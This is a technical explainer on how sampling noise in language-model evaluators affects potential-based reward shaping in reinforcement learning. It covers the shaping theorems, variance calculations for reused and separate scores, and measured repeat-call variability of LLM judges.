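# Reducing the noise in reward-shaping potentials scored by language models: repeated sampling, expected scores and shared randomness

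## What is a shaping potential, and why is it random when a language model supplies it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions work best. At each step the agent is in some state, such as the position of a robot arm and of the drawer in front of it. It takes an action and receives a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of all the rewards to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones; at γ = 1 they count the same. The goal is to find an optimal policy, one with the highest possible expected return, and a task may have several. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and γ together make up a Markov decision process.

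In many tasks the natural reward is sparse, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Although this reward is easy to write, it is hard to learn from. Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that every failed attempt has the same return, so the return doesn't distinguish a near miss from aimless wandering. In their simulated robot tasks, training runs that reached the goal by chance soon learned the task, but many others never reached it. Even after a success, the agent has to work out which of several hundred steps contributed to it.

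The obvious remedy is to give the agent extra reward for progress, which is called reward shaping, but this can go badly wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving toward the goal and not penalizing it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point. The agent earned reward on the half of each lap that took it toward the goal and lost none on the way back.

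### The shaping formula and the 1999 theorem

The cure is to charge for a retreat what the advance paid. Attach to each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. A move from s to s' then earns, on top of the ordinary reward, the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, a cyclist who rides a full circle gains and loses the same amount.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. This property is called policy invariance. To see why it holds, let Q(s, a) be the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. Adding F turns Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term depends only on the state, so the actions in each state keep their order. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that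 without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can change which policies are optimal in some task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

When episodes end, the theorem requires the final state to have zero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample that shows why. Suppose an agent can finish in either of two states, with rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 1000 and 10. If it starts from a state of zero potential, the first ending gives a shaped return of 1000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. This happens because the final state's potential is added on arrival and no later step subtracts it. Setting that potential to zero fixes the problem, and the same rule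 applies to a state in which a time limit cuts the episode short.

Apart from that, the potential can be as wrong as you like without changing which policies are optimal. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, checked this on a three-state task with four potentials, one of them deliberately perverse and 10 to 20 times the size of the rewards. The optimal policy was the same each time, although the perverse potential moved the value of the starting state from 0.9 to −5.05. The theorem does not cover how fast an agent finds an optimal policy, and a bad potential can slow learning by sending exploration in the wrong direction for a long while.

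A good potential approximates the best return obtainable from each state. In one of their tests, on a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. Because this potential is a formula, each square has the same potential on every visit. A language model may give the same square a different potential each time.

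### How an evaluator turns a state into a number

Most tasks have no distance formula, but a language model, or a vision-language model that also accepts images, can often serve as the evaluator by judging progress from general knowledge. Researchers also use this technique, called "LLM-as-judge", to train language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists it as one of three sources of reward.

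The simplest output is a direct score. In the design of Hounwanou and colleagues, a program describes the state in a short caption, and the prompt asks for only a number between 0 and 1 for how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal. The program clips the answer to that range and multiplies it by a constant. This requires about two model calls for every step the agent takes. On a CPU, that would have extended their training run to weeks, so they left the shaping off.

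An evaluator can also write out some reasoning before it gives a score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that language models asked for a verdict on a whole solution often go through its intermediate steps in writing first. The model then computes its verdict from text that includes this reasoning.

The third possibility is that the model gives a preference between two states. Müller and Kudenko show a vision-language model two images and a sentence stating the goal. The model lists what the images have in common, describes how they differ with respect to the goal, and ends with a label: first image, second image, or no preference. A separate small network then learns to assign each image a number that accounts for the labels. The potential is this number, rescaled to stay below 0.9 so that it is less than the reward for the goal. The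 randomness is in the labels. Between rounds of training, the network returns the same number for the same image, so any distortion that a mistaken label causes in the potential stays the same from step to step.

Current systems use several of these methods. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has a model place the agent's progress on an ordered list of task milestones. Müller and Kudenko build their potential from preferences, as described above. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) rewards a search-and-reasoning step by how much it raises the likelihood that a teacher model assigns to the correct answer.

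### Where the randomness comes from

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that for some state the evaluator gives "5" a probability of 0.2, "6" a probability of 0.5 and "7" a probability of 0.3. Over many calls, the scores average 6.1, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. *Grad2Reward* (2026) defines its baseline reward in terms of a judge's verdict drawn at random between True and False, so the same answer can earn full reward on one call and nothing on the next.

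Setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to zero turns the sampling off, so the model always picks the most probable token. In the example, this returns 6, although the average is 6.1. It would also return 6 for a slightly better state, so the score would miss small gains.

Written reasoning adds more randomness. Each word is sampled, and early words affect what follows. If the text happens to mention that the drawer is stuck, the final score will probably be lower. Even when the evaluator is nearly certain to give a particular score after the reasoning it has just written, it may give quite different scores after different reasoning.

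The exact wording of the prompt also shifts the distribution of scores, which Hounwanou and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) bases a reliability measure for automated safety judges partly on how often a verdict flips when someone rewords the rubric without changing its meaning. ("Policy" in that title does not refer to an agent's policy.) An engineer who uses one wording for a whole training run gets the same shift on every call, while changing the wording at random between calls makes the scores vary more.

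Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying outputs even at temperature zero, where sampling should play no part. The main cause is that the number of requests the server processes together varies with its load (quoted in Willison, 2025). A different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change how the last digits are rounded. If two tokens are almost tied, this rounding can change which one ranks higher.

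### Expected score, sampling noise and persistent error

Call the number from one call the raw score, X. The expected score φ(s) is the average of X over all the random choices that the evaluator could make on state s. Then

X = φ(s) + ε,

where the sampling noise ε averages zero and has variance σ². Sampling noise is whatever changes when one repeats the same call.

The expected score may itself be wrong. Let v(s) be the state's true promise on the evaluator's scale, for instance a rescaled version of the best return obtainable from it. The persistent error is φ(s) − v(s), and repeated calls do not reduce it. Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task and submitted every pair in both orders, so an unbiased evaluator would favor the second image about half the time. In four tasks, one of their models favored it in at least 80% of its answers. Reducing this bias requires changing the question,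 for example by swapping the images, because repeating it in the same order has no effect. Some persistent error is harmless, though. If γ = 1 and the evaluator overrates two successive states by the same amount, the excess cancels when one potential is subtracted from the other.

Both kinds of error make the shaping reward less accurate, but only the random error can violate an assumption of the 1999 theorem. The expected score is a fixed function of the state, so it is a valid potential, and the theorem covers it however large the persistent error is. A raw score can change between visits to the same state, whereas the theorem assumes a potential that stays fixed during learning, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. How much this matters in practice depends largely on whether the program stores a state's score or requests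 a new one each time.

### A running example

Suppose an evaluator scores states from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 1 per call. Each step the agent takes raises the expected score by 0.3, so it would cross the whole scale in about 33 steps. We set γ = 1 and ignore persistent error.

The shaping reward for one step is the difference between two raw scores. If their noise is independent, the variances add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, nearly five times the gain it should measure. If the noise is also normally distributed, the shaping reward for a good step is positive only about 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the agent receives a penalty for moving forward.

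The sign of the shaping reward matters because it affects how learning starts. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) works through the first update of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. The estimate rises only if the total reward for the step exceeds (1 − γ) times the estimate's initial value, a threshold that is zero when γ = 1. In a sparse task, the shaping reward is the only reward until the agent reaches the goal, so a wrong sign lowers the estimate for a good action.

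Shaping compares neighboring states, so testing the evaluator on states that are far apart would not reveal this problem. The gap between expected scores of 2 and 8 is more than four standard deviations of the difference, so the evaluator would almost never put two such states in the wrong order. Longer tasks make the problem worse because the same scale covers more steps while the noise per call stays the same. At 100 steps, the gain is 0.1 per step, and the sign is right about 53% of the time.

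There are three ways to get a more precise estimate. The first is to call the evaluator K times on each state and average the raw scores, which divides the variance by K if the calls are independent. The second is to compute the expected score directly from the model's token probabilities, where they are available, as with the 6.1 above. The third is to score successive states using the same random draws (common random numbers), so that their errors are positively correlated and partly cancel in the difference.

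## When does noise in the potential cancel, and when does it reach the learner?

The potential of every state in the middle of an episode enters the shaping reward twice, as a gain when the agent arrives and as a loss when it leaves. If the program uses the same raw score both times, an error in that score cancels over the two steps without extra scoring. This cancellation is limited because most learning algorithms update without first adding up the rewards from the whole episode.

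### One score per visit, or two

In a three-step episode with γ = 1 and a final state of zero potential, the evaluator might score the first three states 4.2, 5.6 and 4.9. The shaping rewards are then 1.4, −0.7 and −4.9, which sum to −4.2, the negative of the first score. If the expected score of the second state is only 4.8, the agent receives 0.8 too much for arriving there and 0.8 too little for leaving.

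Suppose the program discards the 5.6, calls the evaluator again before the second step, and gets 4.5. The second reward becomes 0.4 and the total −3.1. The gap of 1.1 between the two scores of the same state stays in the return.

In general, let X_t be the raw score of the state at step t in an episode of T steps. With one score per visit, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ(γX_{t+1} − X_t) = γᵀX_T − X₀ = −X₀,

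because the final potential is zero. The only noise left is that of the first score, with variance σ², and the agent cannot influence it because it comes before the first action. If the program instead draws X′_t on arrival and a separate X_t on departure, the sum is

−X₀ + Σ γᵗ(X′_t − X_t), with t running from 1 to T − 1.

Each intermediate state now contributes two independent errors. For γ = 1 the variance is σ² + 2(T − 1)σ² = (2T − 1)σ². At T = 50 that is 99σ², so an evaluator with a standard deviation of 1 per call adds noise with a standard deviation of almost 10 to the return, which is nearly the width of the whole 0-to-10 scale. Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the variance over 50 steps only to about 63σ².

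Each score should therefore be kept until the agent has left the state. This also halves the number of language-model calls, from two per step in the design of Hounwanou and colleagues to one.

A program could go further and store each state's score for the whole training run. The potential is then a fixed function of the state, so the 1999 theorem covers it directly, but the sampling noise becomes a persistent error. In the running example, drawing new scores on every visit gives each forward step a shaping reward with the wrong sign on 42% of visits, and these errors average out. With permanent storage, about 42% of the forward steps have the wrong sign every time. The optimal policies stay the same, but the shaping rewards on those steps mislead the agent until the task reward outweighs them.

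### A theorem for potentials that change

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the 1999 theorem to potentials that change over time. They write the shaping reward as

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. The essential condition is that each potential keeps the value it had at the time of the visit. Summing along any fixed sequence of states and actions, they find that every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀, t₀). Averaging over all sequences that can follow an action a in state s gives

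Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, t).

As in the 1999 proof, the best action stays the best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* reach the same result by working backward from the last step, and add that a policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount in the original task as in the shaped one.

The argument still holds if the potential changes abruptly or never stops changing. A raw score drawn afresh on each visit is a potential that changes at random, so the theorem covers it as long as the program reuses the draw. Bahrpeyma lists the remaining conditions. The potentials must be bounded, the program must have each one available when the transition happens, and the final potential must not depend on the last action. Scores between 0 and 10, with the final potential set to zero, meet all of these conditions.

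One can also treat the drawn score as part of the state. The potential is then an ordinary function of this larger state, so the 1999 theorem applies. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) uses the same approach for an agent that rewrites its own memory. The potential depends on how much of the input stream remains and is fixed before the agent samples its action, so the paper adds the stream position to the state and treats the potential as an ordinary function of that state.

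Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a fixed potential has the same effect as adding it to the learner's initial estimates, so an engineer with a good fixed potential could skip the shaping rewards. Devlin and Kudenko show that this equivalence fails for a changing potential, because the initial estimates cannot include scores that the evaluator has yet to produce.

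### Learning from potentials that never settle

Some researchers had argued that an agent could not converge until its shaping reward did. To test this, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents potentials that carried no useful information and never settled. The agents learned a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, receiving −1 per step and +100 at the goal. One group received no shaping. For the second, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a square. For the third, it drew the potential between 0 and the agent's current distance to the goal, which on average rewarded moving away from the goal. Each group had 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, using Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.05.

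All three groups learned the 41-step route, but the shaped agents took longer. The noise was large: a uniform draw between 0 and 50 has a standard deviation of 14.4, so the difference between two such draws has a standard deviation of 20.4, about twenty times the penalty for a step. The small learning rate helped by averaging each estimate over several dozen updates. The maze was also small enough for the agent to revisit every square many times, which an agent with a language-model evaluator usually can't do.

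Their second experiment had two agents in a short coordination game. The best outcome, worth 10, required both to choose the same action, a mismatch cost them 10, and a safe alternative paid 5. Unshaped agents learned the best joint policy in fewer than 10% of cases. With random potentials they learned it more often, because the noise changed what they explored. No pair settled on the losing policy, even when the potentials were biased toward it. With several learners, then, noise can change which stable outcome they reach, though it doesn't create new ones. (A stable outcome here is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone.)

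### Separate draws are right on average

If the program scores each state twice, the cancellation fails in any single episode but still holds on average. Given a move from s to s′, the expected shaping reward is γφ(s′) − φ(s), since both errors average zero. This is an ordinary shaping reward with the expected score as its potential. An agent that maximizes expected return has the same optimal policies whether a reward is noisy or replaced by its mean, so by the 1999 theorem, shaping still leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The extra noise slows learning, but the standard convergence result for Q-learning still applies if the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

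This depends on the two draws having the same mean. Suppose the program scores states in pairs, showing the old state first and the new one second, and the evaluator scores whichever comes second 0.1 points too high. Each intermediate state then adds 0.1 more on arrival than it subtracts on departure. Over 50 steps the agent collects an extra 4.9 points, and it can collect more by taking longer. This is the bicycle problem again, and more calls do not fix it. Müller and Kudenko found that some models favor the second image, so the risk is real for anyone who turns pairwise judgments directly into rewards. A nonlinear transform of the score difference can also make the means unequal.

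Replay buffers store past transitions so that the learner can train on them repeatedly. A stored transition has the same scoring error each time the learner samples it, so ten passes over it do not average the noise as ten new visits would.

### Potentials that change with the policy

The potential can also be learned during training. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict, at each token a language model writes, a bounded measure of how much text is still to come. They suggest using this prediction as a potential, since it rises toward zero as the text nears its end. But the remaining length depends on the current policy, and they warn that if the network is updated together with the policy, "the standard invariance guarantee no longer applies directly". They advise training the network first and then freezing it. This advice is based on theory,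 since they did no reinforcement learning with the network.

Müller and Kudenko, by contrast, keep improving their vision-language potential throughout training and cite the 2012 theorem as justification. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because they concern different guarantees. The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call standard is for fixed potentials, and it does lapse when the potential changes. The 2012 algebra still holds within each episode if every visit keeps its own score. Bahrpeyma makes an exception for potentials that depend on the learner's own value estimates or policy. In that case, the theorem applies to a larger process that includes the learner, so it does not establish invariance in the original task.

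Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that a changing potential can sharply reduce success. Their potential is a weighted sum of five hand-written features, with weights set by a small language model. On a task in which a team of agents must cover several landmarks, the team succeeded 74.4% of the time without shaping. Success fell to 15.2% when the system adopted each new set of weights at once, but rose to 86.7% when it moved gradually toward the new weights. The shaping reward was only about 5% of the size of the task reward, so the drop was not simply a result of shaping outweighing the task reward.

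They attribute the collapse partly to a leftover term, the difference between a state's potential under the old and new weights, which has the same form as X′_t − X_t above. But their weights seem to change between episodes, so the potentials within an episode would still cancel. The replay buffer seems the likelier cause. It held up to 5,000 episodes, so the learner trained on rewards computed under thousands of different potentials.

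Sampling noise from a frozen evaluator is an easier case than either of these. The scores vary, but their distribution for a given state doesn't depend on the policy or on when the state is scored, so old and new transitions agree on average.

### What a learner sees before the sum is complete

Even if a program reuses its draws and the returns telescope, noise in the potential can still affect learning. When the noise cancels completely, so does the shaping. A learner that updates only from the full return at the end of an episode receives only −X₀ from the shaping, which gives it no guidance. Shaping helps because learners use partial sums, where the noise may not cancel.

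The usual partial sum for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behavior in that state. To estimate it, they take the one-step errors

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

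where V is a learned estimate of the return from each state, and add them with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step. At λ = 0 only the first step counts. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel and the full return remains. They point out that δ is itself a shaped reward, with V as the potential, so λ acts as an additional discount applied after shaping.

The noise in this estimate is easy to work out. Set γ = 1, assume a long horizon, and let ε_k be the error of the score k steps after the action. With one reused draw per visit, ε_k enters with weight λ^{k−1} on arrival and −λᵏ on departure. The total is

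−ε₀ + (1 − λ)(ε₁ + λε₂ + λ²ε₃ + …).

Its variance is σ² + σ²(1 − λ)²/(1 − λ²) = 2σ²/(1 + λ). With separate draws, each step contributes an independent error of variance 2σ², weighted by λ^{2k}, so the total is 2σ²/(1 − λ²). V does not affect either result because it does not depend on the evaluator's latest draws.

| λ | One reused draw | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 2.67σ² |
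| 0.9 | 1.05σ² | 10.5σ² |
| 0.95 | 1.03σ² | 20.5σ² |

Scoring every state twice, instead of reusing its first score, multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 at the common setting λ = 0.95. At λ = 0, reuse saves calls but does not reduce the noise, because a single difference contains two independent draws either way. This was the case for the Q-learning agents in the maze.

In the running example, a step forward is worth 0.3 more than standing still for any λ below 1. A one-step learner needs about 89 independent estimates to reduce the standard error of their average to half that difference. A learner with λ = 0.95 needs about 46 if draws are reused and about 910 if they are separate. These figures include only the scoring noise.

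Most of the noise that remains under reuse is the term −ε₀, the error in the score of the state in which the agent chooses its action. Schulman and colleagues prove that subtracting any quantity fixed before the action leaves the policy gradient correct on average, so this error adds variance but does not bias learning. By the same result, the program can remove the error by adding that state's score, X₀, back to the estimate and using a learned function of the state as the baseline instead. The scoring noise then drops to σ²(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), or about 0.026σ² at λ = 0.95.

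As V learns to predict the shaped returns, it approaches the original value minus the expected score φ(s). The expected part of the shaping reward then cancels inside δ, but the sampling noise remains. Late in training, a noisy potential therefore adds variance and gives almost no guidance. One remedy is to shrink the potential gradually toward zero, which the 2012 theorem permits if each visit keeps its own scaled score.

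How much noise in the potential matters depends on the other noise the learner faces. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained language models on mathematics problems and cut each solution into six segments. At each cut they sampled k continuations and took the fraction that reached the right answer as the value of that point. A segment's credit was the change in value across it, so neighboring segments shared an estimate. With k = 4, the randomness of the continuations made up only 4% of the mean squared size of the update, and most of the rest came from other sources, such as which solutions the model happened to write. If the continuation noise is inversely proportional to k, using a single continuation would raise its share to about 14%. But with only six segments per solution, the value can change a lot across each one. An agent that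 takes 33 or 100 small steps has a much weaker signal in each change in value.

### The World Potential Model

Zhao and colleagues deliberately keep the intermediate potentials in their system. For each task, a model generates an ordered list of milestones from the task description and one successful demonstration, and gives each milestone a number between 0 and 1. In the task of cleaning a cup, for example, finding the cup is assigned 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and reaching the sink with it 0.40. A frozen vision-language model then generates written reasoning about the agent's recent history and names the milestone the agent has reached. That milestone's number is the potential Φ(x_t) of the context x_t.

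The shaping reward has the usual form, but they add up later rewards with a factor γλ per step instead of γ. (They write the parameter as ρ and call it process sensitivity. It plays the same part as λ above.) With H steps left, the return from step t is

G_t = Σ (γλ)ˡ r_{t+l} − Φ(x_t) + γ(1 − λ) Σ (γλ)^{k−1} Φ(x_{t+k}) + γ(γλ)^{H−1} Φ(x_T),

where r is the task reward, l runs from 0 to H − 1, and k runs from 1 to H − 1. The third term explains the behavior. A later potential arrives with weight γ(γλ)^{k−1} and departs with weight (γλ)ᵏ. At λ = 1 the two weights are equal and the potential cancels. Below 1 a fraction 1 − λ of it remains. Zhao and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 everywhere, without testing other values, so the next context has a weight of 0.0495 and each later one 6% less than the one before.

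In generalized advantage estimation, a λ below 1 changes only the estimate, and an accurate V removes the resulting bias. The World Potential Model has no learned V, and its potential measures progress so far instead of future return, so λ changes the goal itself. An agent that makes progress early scores higher than one that reaches the same end late. The final potential is 1 after a success and the last score otherwise, rather than zero, so a failure close to the goal scores higher than one far from it. Zhao and colleagues state that their construction gives up classical policy invariance. *Tev* (2026), another progress-reward system, also gives it up deliberately, but keeps the rule that any attempt that passes outscores any that fails.

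The World Potential Model also seems to follow that rule usually. Success earns a reward of 10, and an episode has at most 30 actions. If the starting potential is zero, the return measured from the first step is at least 1.85 for a success on the last possible action, and at most 0.86 for a failure, even if the evaluator rates every context as complete. So the altered goal mainly changes the order among successes and among failures.

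Evaluator noise affects the learner as the formulas predict. Suppose the agent is carrying the cup toward the sink, the true potential is 0.25 at each step, and the evaluator once reports 0.40 by mistake. If the program uses one score per context, the action that led there gains only 0.0495 × 0.15, or about 0.007. The next action loses the full 0.15, although it may have been good. With a correct score, a carrying step would have received a shaping reward of −0.0025.

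Zhao and colleagues compared their method with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at a task and credits every action in an attempt according to how that attempt's final outcome compares with the group's. They trained three language models in two text environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments), with three random seeds each. The table gives success rates in percent, first for outcome-only training and then for training with world potentials.

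| Trained model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.90 → 60.50 | 51.56 → 55.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.70 → 72.10 | 66.40 → 74.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.43 → 53.64 | 42.96 → 46.09 |

All six configurations improved, by 5.08 points on average. In a separate test, the evaluator named the correct milestone in 87% of ALFWorld contexts and 70% of ScienceWorld contexts, yet the largest gain came in ScienceWorld. Potentials with frequent errors can evidently still help. It is harder to tell how much the errors reduced the gains, because the new method both added the potentials and gave each action its own credit, while the baseline gave one credit to the whole attempt. A run with the same step-level credit and several averaged scores per context would isolate the effect of the noise.

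## How noisy are language-model scores in practice?

The running example assumes that scores on a 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 1 per call. To measure the actual standard deviation, researchers submit the same item several times with the same model, prompt and settings. At temperature zero, recent studies found average standard deviations between 0 and about half a point on a 10-point scale. Higher temperatures add more noise. Nearly all of these studies scored finished answers, such as essays, rather than the successive states of an agent. Two essays usually differ in quality by much more than two neighboring states do, so noise that hardly matters for essays can still be too large for shaping.

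### Repeated calls at temperature zero

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four commercial models on one cloud platform: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made every judgment 10 times at temperature zero. One test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and asked for a score from 1 to 10. When Gemini scored answers to the opening questions, the standard deviation over the 10 runs averaged 0.11. Only about 11% of the answers received more than one score, so the standard deviation among those must have averaged about 1 point. The overall average was also low partly because Gemini's mean score was 9.58, which left little room for scores to vary.

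Gemini's average standard deviation rose to 0.21 on follow-up questions, which Ayyagari presented without the earlier conversation. A short caption that leaves out relevant parts of an agent's state might make scores less repeatable in the same way.

When the four models compared two answers instead of scoring one, the chance that two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.71% for Sonnet 4.5 on another. The platform may have returned some stored results instead of computing new ones, so the true rates could be higher.

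In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three models graded 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. The models saw the official grading rules and a reference answer, and scored from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Each model graded every answer three times at temperature zero, with a different random seed each time. The standard deviation of an answer's three scores averaged 0.00 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro. For one answer, GPT-5.4 Pro's scores had a standard deviation of 1.16. These estimates are rough because there were only three scores per answer.

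The largest of the temperature-zero figures comes from an older and smaller model. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o Mini to grade properties such as whether an answer is faithful to its source in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. They fixed the seed and scored 200 items per task 10 times each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the property, or about half a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

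### What the temperature setting adds

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports the same test at three temperatures, with 30 responses scored five times each. The average standard deviation was 0.07 points at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, compares scoring at temperature 0.7 with scoring at zero. Sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated calls, depending on the evaluator. Average severity shifted by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale for all 11 evaluators in the comparison. Lowering the temperature therefore reduced the sampling noise but left the persistent error about the same. According to the audit, repeating the call also makes the estimate more precise without removing the persistent error.

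### Noise within one evaluator and disagreement between evaluators

Scores vary more between evaluators than between repeated runs of the same evaluator. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 score the same 200 items for each property. The standard deviation across the three models was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times that of repeated calls to GPT-4o Mini. They call this a ratio of variances, but it is a ratio of standard deviations, and the variances differ by a factor of about 5 to 17. In the Thai study, the standard deviation was 0.71 across the three models and 0.39 or less within each model. Three human examiners grading the same answers differed even more, with a standard deviation of 1.32.

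Part of the disagreement is a constant offset. Mistral's mean faithfulness score was 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini's was 0.823. But the evaluators also ranked the items differently, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68. One reason was that GPT-4o Mini marked answers as unfaithful unless the source explicitly stated a causal link, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separate these sources by splitting the variance of scores into components. For a given model under test, they write the score of answer j to question i by evaluator l as

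X = μ + a_i + b_ij + c_l + e_ijl.

Here μ is the model's average score, a_i is the effect of the question, and b_ij is the effect of the particular answer, since a model writes a different one each time. The offset c_l is how far evaluator l scores above or below the panel's mean on average. The residual e_ijl is everything else. With n questions, m answers to each, and J evaluators drawn from a panel of P, the variance of the overall mean is

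σ_a²/n + σ_b²/(nm) + σ_e²/(nmJ) + (σ_c²/J) × (P − J)/(P − 1).

The last term contains neither n nor m, so more questions or answers do not reduce it. It disappears only when every member of the panel takes part.

Zhu and colleagues estimated the variance components on MT-Bench, using five models as both test subjects and evaluators. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variances were 0.634 for questions, 0.076 for generation (the differences between answers to one question), 0.339 for evaluator offsets and 0.564 for the residual. With 80 questions, one answer to each and one evaluator, the question, generation and residual components together add only 0.016 to the variance of the mean, while the offset adds 0.339. A single randomly chosen evaluator disagreed with the whole panel about which model was best roughly half the time, whether it made 5 calls per question or 50. Zhu and colleagues propose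 rotating through the evaluators so that the offsets cancel, which lowered the disagreement rate to 20% at 5 calls per question and 0.2% at 50.

The residual is not a measurement of repeat-call noise, because each evaluator scored each answer only once. It also includes an evaluator's particular reaction to a question or an answer, such as a dislike of long replies. That reaction is probably a large part of it, since the evaluators ran at temperature zero. In the Thai study, standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39 correspond to variances of only about 0.06 and 0.15. Splitting the residual in this way shows what each kind of repetition can reduce:

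| What one repeats | What shrinks | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same call on the same answer | Repeat-call noise | The evaluator's offset and its reaction to that answer |
| The question, with new answers | Generation variance and part of the residual | The effect of the question and the evaluator's offset |
| The test, with new questions | Question variance, generation variance and the residual | The evaluator's offset |
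| The scoring, with other evaluators | Offsets and the residual | Errors that the whole panel shares |

In shaping, the evaluator scores states instead of answers, and real differences between states are the signal that the potential should pick up. The offset, which dominates a benchmark score, almost disappears from the shaping reward if the same evaluator scores both states. At γ = 0.99, an offset of one point leaves only −0.01 per step. The evaluator's biases on particular states cancel only if they are similar for neighboring states.

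Rotating evaluators from one state to the next would therefore make shaping worse. With an offset variance of 0.339 and a panel of five, the difference between two evaluators' offsets has a standard deviation of 0.92 points, three times the gain of one step in the running example. An engineer who wants several evaluators should have all of them score every state.

### Why a small spread can hide the gain of one step

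Studies of evaluators often report reliability, which is roughly the share of score variance that comes from real differences between items. If V is the variance of the items' expected scores, the reliability of a single call is V/(V + σ²). In the essay audit, 9 of 12 evaluators reached 0.80 on a similar index with one call per essay.

Reliability depends on how much the items vary. In the running example, states spread evenly over the 0-to-10 scale have a variance of 100/12, or about 8.3. With σ = 1, the reliability is 8.3/9.3 = 0.89, which most researchers would call good. But the same evaluator gets the sign of a one-step gain right only 58% of the time.

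The next table shows the chance that the better of two states in the running example receives the higher score. The calculation uses the measured figures, converted to a 0-to-10 scale, and assumes that the noise is independent and normally distributed.

| Standard deviation per call | Measured for | Gap of 3 | Gap of 0.3 (33 steps) | Gap of 0.1 (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, opening questions | over 99% | 96% | 72% |
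| 0.25 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Thai essays | over 99% | 80% | 61% |
| 0.39 | GPT-5.4 Pro, Thai essays | over 99% | 71% | 57% |
| 0.54 | GPT-4o Mini, noisiest property | over 99% | 65% | 55% |
| 1.00 | Running example | 98% | 58% | 53% |

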